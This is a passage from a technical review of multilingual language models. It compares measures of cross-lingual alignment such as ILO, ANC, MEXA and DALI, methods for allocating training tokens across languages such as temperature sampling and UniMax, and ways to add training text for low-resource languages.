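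where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a dimension's values in the two languages. CKA is high if sentences that lie close together in one language also do so in the other. ANC is high if each dimension rises and falls with the same sentences in both.

CKA gives far more weight to dimensions that vary a lot. Suppose vectors have two unrelated dimensions, and the first has 100 times the variance of the second. If the correlation between translations is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, CKA is 0.81. Swapping the two correlations lowers CKA to 0.01. ANC is 0.5 in both cases.

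### Mixture dominance

Dominance under a Gaussian mixture, which Holmström and colleagues adapted from work by Nadav Shani and Ali Basirat, uses single tokens and needs no translations. It first reduces the token vectors to the few directions that account for 98% of their variance. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens and measures the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.

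The score is 0 when every token fits its own language best. If ten languages had identical clouds, only about one token in ten would fit its own language best, so the score would be about 0.9.

### Counting neighbours with ILO

Wilie and colleagues designed ILO to measure how much languages mix locally. It pools the vectors from all languages and finds each vector's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The invented example below uses three neighbours per word and five languages: Fijian, English, Spanish, Indonesian and Chinese.

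| Fijian word | Three nearest neighbours | Other languages among them |
|---|---|---|
| *ika* | fish (English), *pescado* (Spanish), *ikan* (Indonesian) | 3 |
| *mataka* | morning (English), *pagi* (Indonesian), *siwa* (Fijian) | 2 |
| *kania* | eat (English), *kana* (Fijian), *siwa* (Fijian) | 1 |
| *na* | *e*, *ka*, *sa* (all Fijian) | 0 |

The bridge score $B$ is the share of words whose neighbours include enough other languages. With a threshold of two, *ika* and *mataka* qualify, so $B$ = 0.5. The reachability score $R$ is the share of the other languages that appear anywhere in the table. Three of the four do, and Chinese is missing, so $R$ = 0.75. ILO is their harmonic mean:

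$$\text{ILO} = \frac{2BR}{B+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 0.75} = 0.6$$

Holmström and colleagues used five neighbours, a threshold of three languages and 10,000 tokens per language. With so many tokens, a single stray neighbour is enough to count a language as reached, so $R$ is probably close to 1 for most models and the bridge score determines the result.

ILO doesn't measure whether neighbours mean the same thing, so a model that scattered the tokens of all languages at random would score close to 1.

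### Which measures predict transfer

To test the measures, Holmström and colleagues trained each of the 21 models on English examples of five tasks and tested it on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. The tasks included reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and naming a text's topic. A model's transfer score is its average result in the other languages. The models came from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3) and had between 125 million and 14 billion parameters.

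| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant link | Link within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | yes (p = 0.014) |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | no (p = 0.40) |
| Mixture dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | no (p = 0.056) |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | no (p = 0.93) |

The last column matters because the model families differ in training data and design, so a measure could correlate with transfer merely by giving every Qwen3 model a high score and every OPT model a low one. To check for this, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times and counted how often the correlation was at least as high as the real one. ILO passed this test and ANC did not. Without OPT, which was trained mostly on English, ILO's correlation fell to 0.78 and ANC's to 0.64.

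### How mixture dominance misjudged XGLM

XGLM's training text covered 30 languages, and it transfers much better than OPT. Mixture dominance nevertheless gives both the same score.

| Model | Transfer | Mixture dominance | ILO | Directions holding 98% of variance | Average similarity of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 | 0.99 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.86 |
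| XGLM-4.5B | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.99 |

Holmström and colleagues traced the error to anisotropy, the uneven use of the vector space. In Qwen3-8B, two of the 4,096 directions account for 98% of the variance, so the calculation discards all the others. A probe trained on those two directions identified the language no better than chance, while one trained on the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The clouds overlap because the calculation discards the directions that separate the languages, and the score of 0.90 is about what ten identical clouds would give.

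In XGLM-4.5B, the variance is spread over 1,702 directions. The calculation keeps these directions, so the languages' clouds stay apart and the score is close to 0. In both models, the score depends more on how the variance is spread than on how much the languages share. The same effect appeared in BLOOM-560M after instruction tuning. The number of directions fell from 20 to 2 and mixture dominance rose from 0.21 to 0.84, while ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37.

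Anisotropy may also explain CKA's poor result, because CKA gives extra weight to a few high-variance directions. Holmström and colleagues argue instead that a shift common to all vectors inflates CKA. This is less likely, since their formula subtracts the mean from each column, which removes any such shift.

ILO was more stable. Subtracting the average vector before looking for neighbours changed token-level ILO by only 0.003 on average, but it changed the sentence-level version by up to 0.127, so the token-level version is safer.

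### Where ILO may fail

ILO was also misleading for XGLM-7.5B, which has the lowest ILO of the five XGLM models (0.24) but the best transfer score (0.60). BLOOM-560M has almost the same ILO but a transfer score of only 0.44. When Holmström and colleagues trained XGLM-7.5B on the five tasks, its ILO rose by between 0.18 and 0.29, so its earlier score understated how far its languages could mix.

The evidence for ILO also comes from only ten languages in five language families, and all ten have plenty of text online: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Nine of them are under-represented in OPT, but testing them doesn't show how ILO would work for a language like Fijian, which has little text anywhere. Wilie and colleagues included 13 low-resource languages among their 31 and found lower ANC for pairs that involved one. This shows that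 ANC responds to a lack of text, but not that it predicts how well a model performs.

ILO was better for comparing models, but auditors more often want to compare languages within one model, and ANC did at least as well at that. When Holmström and colleagues calculated ANC between each language and English, its correlation with transfer across a model's nine languages had a median of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for ILO.

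Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, also compared languages within models. They tested 27 ways of scoring alignment, not including ILO, on 44 languages and six models. No method was best in every case, but ANC was best more often than any other.

### Scoring a language by its closeness to English

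Several other measures score each language by how close its vectors are to those of English. The simplest, *Language Ranker* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), compares the last token's vector for a sentence with that for its English translation, and averages their cosine similarity over five layers and up to 2,000 sentence pairs. In Llama 2, German scored 0.72, Chinese 0.55 and Kannada 0.24.

Those similarity scores are hard to confirm. On exam questions, Llama 2 scored at about the level of guessing in both German and Kannada, so its accuracy can't be used to check them. Gemma 7B did well enough to compare, and it was more accurate in languages with higher similarity to English. But that similarity may partly reflect common ancestry or a shared script. In three of the four models, Western Frisian, a small language closely related to English, had a higher similarity score than Tamil, which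 has far more speakers.

The shifts described earlier also distort raw similarity. Suppose sentences in one language have a similarity of 0.95 to their English translations and 0.96 to unrelated English sentences, while in another language the figures are 0.60 and 0.30. Language Ranker would rank the first language higher, even though the model can match sentences with their translations only in the second.

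MEXA, from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, avoids this by counting correct matches:

$$\text{MEXA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},c_{ji}\}\right)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between sentence $i$ in the language under test and sentence $j$ in English. A sentence counts as 1 if it and its translation are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the other language. If the similarities were random, a sentence in a set of 100 would count as 1 about once in 199 tries. Across nine models, MEXA's average correlation with accuracy on three multiple-choice tests was 0.90. For Gemma 7B, its correlation with reading comprehension was 0.93, compared with 0.77 for raw similarity.

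A high MEXA score means that a model's English ability can carry over to other languages, but this helps little if the model is weak in English. Llama 2's MEXA score was about twice that of OLMo, another open model, but Llama 2 averaged 30% on reading comprehension in other languages, while OLMo averaged 36%. In English, Llama 2 scored only 48%, compared with 77% for OLMo.

MEXA can cover many languages because it needs little text. Kargaran and colleagues prepared 103 Bible verses in about 1,400 combinations of language and script. The correlations were somewhat lower with these verses than with FLORES, partly because Bible translations can use old spellings. Models may also have memorised verses, especially in English.

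### Alignment question by question

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed DALI to explain why a model fails on a particular question, which a language's average score cannot do. One of their examples begins "I am a cat" and offers "Meow!" and "Woof!" as continuations, with *Miaou !* and *Ouaf !* in the French version. DALI counts the question as aligned if both correct translation pairs, such as "I am a cat. Meow!" and *Je suis un chat. Miaou !*, are more similar than both mismatched pairs.

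With only two options, random similarities would pass this test one time in six. A stricter version also requires the translations to be more similar than two different continuations in the same language, but Ravisankar and colleagues warn that it can still produce false positives.

Across 24 languages, questions that models answered correctly in both English and the other language were aligned more often than questions they answered correctly only in English. To test whether misalignment causes errors, Ravisankar and colleagues took vectors from the English version of a question and copied them into the model's middle layers as it processed the version it had answered incorrectly. This corrected more answers than copying vectors from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter. They ran this experiment only on Llama 3.1 8B and its officially supported languages, so the result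 may not hold for low-resource languages.

### When English is the wrong yardstick

Language Ranker, MEXA and DALI, as their designers use them, rest on the assumption that a model works best in a language when it treats that language like English. This assumption is often reasonable. When Al Ali and colleagues predicted translation quality between pairs of the 44 languages, the best predictions relied almost entirely on how close each language was to English, and gave the direct similarity between the two languages a weight of at most 12%.

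Among seven pairs of closely related languages, however, the direct similarity received a weight of 84% to 88%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model can use a close relative without going through English. A model may therefore handle a language with a well-represented relative better than that language's closeness to English implies.

Closeness to English can also be a fault. A model that has aligned Greek and English perfectly may answer a Greek question about traffic rules with British law. None of the three measures tests whether the model can write well in a given language.

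### Comparing the structure of sentences

Averaging a sentence's token vectors hides how the tokens relate to one another. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) therefore linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree, favouring links between tokens with nearby vectors. To compare the trees of a sentence and its translation, they counted how many tokens they had to insert or delete to turn one tree into the other, then divided this count by the length of the longer sentence.

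In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the trees for German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were fairly close to the English ones. The trees for the low-resource languages Aranese (spoken in Spain), Guarani and Jinghpaw (spoken in Myanmar) were further away. Cosine similarity between average vectors was near 0.9 for all seven languages, so it barely distinguished them. Sakajo and colleagues concluded that the structural distance between languages depends on how familiar the model is with them.

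Tokenization may explain much of this. In Gemma 3, the test sentences averaged 27 tokens in English, 35 in German and 55 in Jinghpaw. Turning a tree with 27 tokens into one with 55 takes at least 28 insertions, which puts the distance at about 0.5 before any difference in structure is counted. For German, the same calculation gives about 0.23. The three low-resource languages also rank in the same order by distance and by token count, with Aranese lowest and Jinghpaw highest.

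The measure also failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar languages in Olmo 3 7B, a model trained mainly on English. By this measure, all seven languages were about equally far from English, but the model scored 35 out of 100 on BLEU, a translation metric, when translating from German and 2 when translating from Jinghpaw. Sakajo and colleagues could test how tokenization affects the distances by comparing only sentences with similar token counts.

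### Crowded vectors in a model that transfers well

Meyer and Buys found that, within a model, languages with less text tend to have more crowded vectors. But the comparison of 21 models shows that a model with more crowded vectors is not necessarily worse. Random pairs of vectors have an average similarity of 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, yet Qwen3-8B has a transfer score of 0.67 and OPT-6.7B has 0.41. BLOOM-560M has less crowded vectors than either, but transfers about as poorly as OPT-6.7B.

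The two findings are compatible because a model's overall level of crowding can depend on a harmless shift common to all its vectors. If the average similarity is 0.98 for English and 0.99 for Fijian in one model, and 0.30 for English and 0.50 for Fijian in another, Fijian is the more crowded language in both, but these figures do not show which model is better at Fijian.

The studies also measured different things. Meyer and Buys drew each pair from a single language and found the most consistent pattern in the last layer. Holmström and colleagues pooled ten languages and used the layer where sharing peaked, usually near the middle. In Qwen3, similarity drops sharply in the last two layers. Crowding can therefore help compare languages in the same model at the same layer, but is a poor way to rank models.

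### Choosing a measure for an audit

Most of these measures require access to a model's hidden representations, which outsiders do not have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. For such models, Al Ali and colleagues suggest a rough substitute that needs only the tokenizer and measures how well tokens line up between translations. This substitute was a considerably worse predictor of performance than measures based on vectors.

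With an open model, Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting ILO together with the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance and the average similarity of random pairs. No single measure covers everything an auditor might ask:

| Question | Measure | Data needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model tell this language from others? | Linear probe | Text labelled by language | May react to script or subject; Match@Peak is no substitute, since it mostly reflects the vocabulary |
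| Are the language's own words crowded together? | Cosine similarity and IsoScore | Equal samples of text in each language | Shifts inflate cosine similarity; word fragments can distort both |
| Which model mixes its languages most? | ILO on tokens | Equal samples of comparable text in each language | Ignores meaning; understated XGLM-7.5B; unproven for low-resource languages |
| Which languages does the model represent most like English? | ANC | Parallel sentences | Did not predict transfer among models of the same family |
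| How much English ability can carry over? | MEXA | About 100 parallel sentences | Treats English as the standard; models may have memorised the text |
| Why did the model fail this question? | DALI, followed by swapping vectors | The same test questions in both languages | Chance matches when there are few options |
| Does the model do worse than expected in this language? | Performance realisation ratio | Test scores from many models | Hides failures that all models share |

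## How to divide a training budget among languages

Every token a model trains on takes computing time, so developers fix a token budget in advance and decide how much of it each language gets. Giving languages with little text more than their share of the available data usually improves the model's performance in those languages and somewhat worsens it in languages with more text. The benefit shrinks when the model trains on the same text too many times.

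### The representation ratio

Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, compared each language's share of a model's training with its share of the world's native speakers. They called the result the representation ratio:

$$R(\ell) = \frac{t_\ell}{s_\ell / w}$$

Here $t_\ell$ is the share of training spent on language $\ell$, $s_\ell$ is its number of native speakers, and $w$ is the world's population. If 1% of people speak a language natively and it gets 0.25% of the training, its ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the language's share of training equals its native speakers' share of the world's population.

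For the languages in mT5, an earlier Google model, the ratios ran from about one seventh to over 900. Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi had the five lowest ratios, and each has at least 50 million native speakers. European languages tended to have higher ratios than others. Odia, which has 33 million native speakers in India, had a ratio of zero because mT5 did not include it.

A filter caused some of the shortage of Chinese text in mC4, the corpus used to train mT5. The filter dropped pages with words on a blocklist, but some of the Chinese entries were also parts of harmless words. When Chung and colleagues removed those entries, the amount of Chinese text more than doubled.

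The ratio excludes second-language speakers, who make up most of the speakers of English and Swahili. It therefore makes English look more over-represented than a count of all speakers would.

### Three ways to spend 90 billion tokens

Suppose a developer has a budget of 90 billion tokens for three languages, with 1, 10 and 200 billion tokens of text available. Proportional (or natural) sampling divides the budget in the ratio 1:10:200.

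Temperature sampling computes its more equal shares as

$$q_\ell = \frac{p_\ell^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}$$

where $p_\ell$ is the language's share of the available text, $q_\ell$ its share of the training, and $\tau$ the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives proportional sampling, and a very high one gives every language almost the same share. At a temperature of 3.3, the ratio 1 : 10 : 200 becomes about 1 : 2 : 5.

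Chung and colleagues proposed UniMax, which limits the number of passes through any language's text. Starting with the smallest language, it assigns each one an equal share of the remaining budget, up to that limit. With a limit of four passes, the smallest language in the example can use only 4 billion tokens of its 30 billion share. The middle language's share is half of the remaining 86 billion, or 43 billion, but it can use only 40 billion. The largest gets the last 46 billion.

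| Text available (billions of tokens) | Proportional | Temperature 3.3 | UniMax, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 11 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 23 | 40 |
| 200 | 85.3 | 56 | 46 |

Temperature sampling goes through the smallest language's text 11 times but uses barely a quarter of the largest language's. UniMax gives the smallest language less and the middle one nearly twice as much. Its allocation depends heavily on the maximum number of passes allowed through each language's text. With a limit of one pass, UniMax would give the three languages 1, 10 and 79 billion tokens.

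Real corpora are far more unequal than this example. On mC4, with a budget of a trillion tokens, a temperature of 3.33 repeats the smallest languages over 100 times. But temperature sampling is still common, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (October 2026), which studies up to 200 languages, still uses an exponent of 0.3, equivalent to the same temperature of 3.33.

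### Why repeated text loses value

A model learns most from text it predicts badly. After several passes through the same Fijian sentence, it may give *mataka* ("morning") a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.002. The word then adds only 0.1 to the loss, so another pass teaches the model little. The model may also have memorised the sentence without learning anything that helps it predict other Fijian sentences.

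Memorisation shows up as rising loss on new text while loss on the training text keeps falling. Chung and colleagues looked for this pattern in Yoruba, the smallest language in their corpus, using a temperature of 3.33. They saw no clear sign of it in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a weak sign at 3.7 billion and an obvious one at 13 billion. The smallest model also began to memorise when they trained it for longer. Earlier experiments with small models may therefore have made heavy repetition look safer than it is.

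Repeating one language's data may also harm the model's performance in other languages. Chung and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and others in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times could do as much harm as halving the size of the model. Repetition also multiplies errors in the corpus. In the original mC4, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi contained well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages.

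The best limit is less clear. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) allows six passes, citing evidence that returns fall quickly after four. Chung and colleagues compared limits of one, five and ten passes and got average scores of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8 on a question-answering test. The differences are small and show no clear trend. Of the nine languages tested, probably only Telugu and Swahili had little enough text for the limit to matter.

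### What rebalancing gains and costs

Chung and colleagues compared the three methods on the same question-answering test. The table shows results for their 13-billion-parameter models, with UniMax limited to one pass.

| Method | English share of training (%) | English score | Bengali score | Swahili score | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | about 48 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 82.2 |
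| Temperature 3.33 | about 6 | 77.8 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| UniMax | about 1.5 | 78.1 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 84.4 |

Cutting English from about half of the training text to under 2% lowered the English score by one point and raised the Bengali score by nearly six. The true loss in English may be larger, because all the models also trained on sample questions in every test language before the test, which could make up for some of the missing text.

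The developers of Gamayun, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 languages, chose differently. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that temperature sampling and UniMax improved the model's performance in low-resource languages but worsened it in English and Russian. The developers kept proportional sampling because English and Russian were their priority. The two groups broadly agree about the trade-off but had different goals for their models.

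None of the three methods accounts for how many people speak a language. For example, Tamil and Icelandic have similar amounts of text in the updated mC4 (17 and 13 billion characters), but Tamil has 85 million speakers and Icelandic has 370,000. With those speaker numbers and a world population of 8 billion, their representation ratios would be roughly as follows.

| Method | Tamil | Icelandic |
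|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.06 | 10 |
| Temperature 3.33 | 0.7 | 160 |
| UniMax, one pass | 0.35 | 60 |

Icelandic's ratio is about 200 times Tamil's, whichever method the developer chooses. Chung and colleagues see arguments for both treating languages equally and treating speakers equally, and hope that future methods will consider both.

### How much English a mixture can hold

Foroutan and colleagues found almost no curse of multilinguality in experiments with up to 400 languages. They also tested how much English a training mixture can contain before performance in other languages declines. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the English share from 0% to 100%.

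In one series, the total budget was fixed at 100 billion tokens, so adding English left fewer tokens for the other languages. The average loss in those languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40% of the data, then rose. In a second series, the other languages always had 90 billion tokens, and English was added to that. Their loss hardly changed even when English made up 60% of the data.

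The comparison suggests that English itself does little harm and that the damage comes from displacing text in other languages. But reaching 60% English in the second series means training on 225 billion tokens instead of 90 billion. A developer with a fixed budget is in the same position as the first series, where more English means less text in other languages.

The 40% figure is also specific to this experiment. At 40%, the other languages still shared 60 billion tokens, which temperature sampling spread more evenly among them. With a smaller budget or more languages, they might run short of tokens before that point. The results are weighted averages, so they could hide a decline in a single small language.

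### English and Russian as pivots

Foroutan and colleagues next asked which large language works best as a "pivot" to support smaller ones. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on two overlapping groups of languages. One contained mainly Slavic languages, such as Ukrainian, Czech and Polish, and the other contained languages written in Cyrillic, including Kazakh and Tajik. The pivot was English, Russian or an equal mixture of the two.

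English and Russian worked about equally well as pivots for the Slavic group up to a pivot share of 50%, even though Russian is related to the other languages in that group. Russian was slightly better only from about 60%, when the other languages had little text of their own. A mixture of English and Russian gave the lowest loss in both language groups.

Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English contributes a wide range of subjects, while Russian contributes similar words and grammar. They did not test this explanation, for example by using English text that covers fewer subjects. The result also does not settle whether English is a good pivot in general. Chung and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Malkin and others that ranked English among the least helpful of 22 languages to include in training, whereas *ATLAS* found it among the most helpful.

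### Does the order of languages matter?

A developer can also change the mixture during training. Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules using models with 3 billion parameters:

- all languages from the start
- English alone for the first quarter, then all languages
- English alone for the first quarter, English with Arabic, Chinese and Russian for the second, then all languages
- those four languages for the first quarter, then all languages

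The remaining languages ended with nearly the same loss under every schedule, even when they joined only halfway through. Each time new languages joined, the loss in the earlier ones rose temporarily. English did better when it came first, but Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of English tokens in those schedules.

The Gamayun developers drew the opposite conclusion from a different experiment. They began training with about 37% English text and later raised the share to about 70%. On English tests, the resulting model matched one trained on over 70% English throughout, and it did better on multilingual tests. But the staged model was also trained on more text in other languages, so the amount of text could again explain the result. A third possible cause is that the later stage replaced much of the lower-quality web text.

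*mmBERT* (2025) reports rapid gains in Tigrinya and Faroese when training included them only in its last 100 billion tokens. This shows that a model can learn a language late in training, but not that adding it late is better than adding it early, because the comparison was with mixtures that left these languages out.

### Balancing by bytes or information

Proportional sampling uses the same fraction of every language's text, so it makes little difference whether developers count tokens, bytes or characters, as long as they use one unit throughout. The unit matters when they want to give languages equal shares. If they divide 60 billion tokens between English and a language with a token premium of 3, an equal split by tokens gives each language 30 billion, but an equal split by content gives English 15 billion and the other language 45 billion.

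Shani and colleagues therefore recommend that developers balance languages by bytes, information or morphemes (the meaningful parts of words) instead of raw tokens. To balance by bytes, developers correct for each language's byte premium. To balance by information, they could use parallel text to estimate how many tokens each language needs for the same content.

The evidence for these proposals is uneven:

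- **Bytes:** Arnett and Bergen's disputed experiment with byte-scaled text used single-language models, so it did not test a shared mixture. Arnett and colleagues scaled the training text of tokenizers by the byte premium, and *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) did so for training data in 18 languages. Both used the correction to make languages comparable, which is different from testing whether it improves a shared model.
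- **Characters:** UniMax measures text in characters. But Chung and colleagues used characters for all three methods they compared, so their results do not show whether the unit made a difference.
- **Information and morphemes:** Shani and colleagues cite no experiment that trained a multilingual model on a mixture balanced in either way.

A better unit would also do little for the smallest languages. If a corpus has 70 million tokens of Fijian and the developer allows four passes, Fijian gets at most 280 million tokens, whatever unit is used to calculate its share.

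### What open models chose

Few developers publish their mixtures. The table compares four models whose developers did. An arrow marks a change from the first stage of training to a later one.

| Model | Languages | Share of text in languages other than English (%) | Treatment of small languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 (September 2025) | 1,811 | 41 → 33 | natural proportions |
| Gamayun (December 2025) | 12 | at most 63 → 30 | natural proportions |
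| TildeOpen (March 2026) | 34 | 62 | up to 2.5 passes |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | 100 filtered, plus a sample of the rest | 29 → 18 | natural proportions, as far as described |

The Apertus percentages refer to the text prepared for each stage, and those for Apertus 1.5 leave out translations and legal texts.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe Swiss models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted to cover far more languages than other open models, so they included every language in FineWeb2 and kept each at its natural frequency. For 20 large languages, they used a classifier to keep the best third of the documents, and later the best tenth. They considered the other languages too small for quality filtering, so they kept a random third of those documents, and later a random tenth, to preserve the proportions found on the web.

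This preserved the proportions but discarded text in languages that already had little. Keeping all of that text might have used relatively little of the training budget, since the languages outside the largest 25 made up only about 8% of the non-English text in Foroutan and colleagues' natural mixture of 400 languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report testing this.

Their mixture experiments mainly compared sources of English text. In one, they replaced 30% of the mixture with educational English web pages for the last part of a small model's training. This cut the share of other languages from about 41% to 29%, but the model's average accuracy in them changed only from 44.3% to 44.6%. That fits the finding that adding a fair amount of English does little harm to performance in other languages, at least for a short stretch of training.

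In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the earlier models further and added images and sound. They extended the quality filter from 20 languages to 100 and again took a random tenth of the text in the remaining languages. In the last main stage, they raised the share of maths and code from 15% to 41% of the text to improve reasoning. General English text and text in other languages shrank by similar proportions, so the smaller languages did not lose out to English web pages.

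The Latvian company Tilde designed TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters, for equal quality across European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that English makes up only 20% of the 2 trillion training tokens. The developers repeated text in smaller languages until each language reached 26.1 billion tokens, the amount available for Swedish, or came close to the limit of 2.5 passes through the data. Estonian rose from 15.4 to 26.1 billion tokens and Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion. The developers kept the limit low to reduce memorisation and save some text for later training.

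The mixture also changed during training, with nearly equal shares in the first 7.5% and last 25%, and shares closer to the natural distribution of the data in between. The shares could not be exactly equal because the two balanced phases had 650 billion tokens, or about 19 billion per language, while Icelandic had only 3.9 billion even after repetition.

Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three in EuroLLM's and almost ten in that of Google's Gemma 2. About half of EuroLLM's training text was English. The test was small, with two editors and a few thousand words per model. TildeOpen scored lower than Gemma 2 on translated MMLU questions, with 59.9% against 69.3%.

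Bergmanis and colleagues credit their sampling for TildeOpen's better language quality. But the model also has a tokenizer designed to treat its main languages equally, and its developers filtered the text differently. They don't report training a second model with the same tokenizer and data but a different mix of languages, so it is unknown how much the sampling contributed.

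## How to add training text for languages that have little

Resampling only repeats existing text. To get more, developers can search the web more thoroughly, scan printed material, pay speakers to write or translate, or use software to translate or generate text. Of these methods, only software translation and generation have quickly added billions of tokens to small languages. Models trained on translated text do well on standard tests but less well on local idiom and culture. If a language has only a small corpus, continuing to train an existing multilingual model on it usually works better than training a new model from scratch.

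### More text from the web

Careful cleaning can produce a better model from the same crawl. When Penedo and colleagues tested the FineWeb2 pipeline, model scores generally rose with each stage. In 11 of 14 languages, the finished corpus produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora. In some languages, a corpus that experts had built for that language alone produced better models than FineWeb2.

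Small languages that are closely related to a large one need an extra filter, because over 90% of the documents labelled as the small language can actually be in the large one. For each language, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in it and rare in others. For Fijian, *kania* ("to eat something") might qualify, but *na* would not, because Polish and Portuguese have it too. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained no words from the language's list. The pipeline dropped these documents unless their web address indicated the language. In a manual check of three languages, the filter improved precision by almost 30% for some.

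Filtering cannot help a language that has almost no text on the web. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Searching more of the web adds text. HPLT 2.0, described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025), has 2.0 billion tokens of Basque. Oepen and colleagues used almost five times as much raw Common Crawl data for HPLT 3.0 and got 3.2 billion Basque tokens.

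A larger corpus is not always better. Oepen and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens from each of four corpora, and MADLAD-400, which is older and smaller than HPLT 3.0, gave the best results. They could not explain why. They left Basque and Galician out of the comparison because scores in these languages did not rise steadily during training. Corpus quality is therefore hardest to test in the languages that most need more text. The planned HPLT 4.0 will include the text from before deduplication and filtering, so that other researchers can try their own filters.

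### Print, broadcasts and commissioned text

Some text exists only on paper. Massey University's *AI speaks English* (2026) describes how Surangika Ranathunga's team digitises such text with optical character recognition, which turns images of pages into text. Recognition errors end up in the training data unless someone corrects them. Broadcasts need speech recognition instead, which has to be trained on transcribed speech in the language.

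People can also write or translate new text. Ranathunga's team has spent three years working on a collection of over 100,000 parallel sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and says that a lack of funding is a constant problem. SMOL, a dataset cited by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, contains professional translations in 115 under-represented languages.

Commissioned text alone is too scarce to train a model. At 30 tokens per sentence, 100,000 sentences come to about 3 million tokens, while even small web corpora often have tens of millions. The sentences are more valuable for tasks that need only about a hundred of them, such as making a tokenizer much fairer or measuring how well a model aligns a language with English.

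### Parallel text from the web

Software can also find existing translations. Oepen and colleagues split web documents into sentences, roughly translated them into English, and used these translations to match documents with their English counterparts. After cleaning, they had about 1.1 billion sentence pairs for 28 European languages, with over 120 million for Danish but only about 350,000 for Norwegian Nynorsk. The method needs an existing translation system for the language, so it works worst where parallel text is scarcest.

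Much of this text is poor. To build *AfriqueLLM*, a set of models for African languages, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a billion sentence pairs and kept only 4 million after automatically scoring the pairs for quality.

Developers can also choose when and how to use parallel text. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) compared four training recipes at equal budgets. At 180 billion tokens, the choice of recipe made little difference to English performance, with average scores on English tests ranging from 49.3 to 50.0.

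### Translated text against native text

Machine translation can multiply the text available in a small language. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. The resulting corpus has 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as much Irish. To choose among translation systems, they asked one native speaker of each of seven languages to rate ten documents per system, but the seven did not include Maltese or Irish.

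They then trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or native text from HPLT 2.0. The models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. These models needed only 28 billion tokens to reach the native models' final score.

The gain does not show that translated text is better than native text of the same quality, because the English source came from a strict selection of web pages and HPLT 2.0 had no equivalent filter. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could explain the whole gain. Many of the tests were also translated from English, and in most of them the questions resembled the translated corpus more closely than the native one.

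Models trained on native Norwegian text were better than those trained on translated text at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, and they kept this lead throughout training. In blind comparisons of fluency, people more often chose the models trained on native text in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, but in Norwegian Bokmål they more often chose the models trained on translated text. Some of these comparisons rest on as few as 20 judgments. An AI judge had found no loss of fluency from training on translated text.

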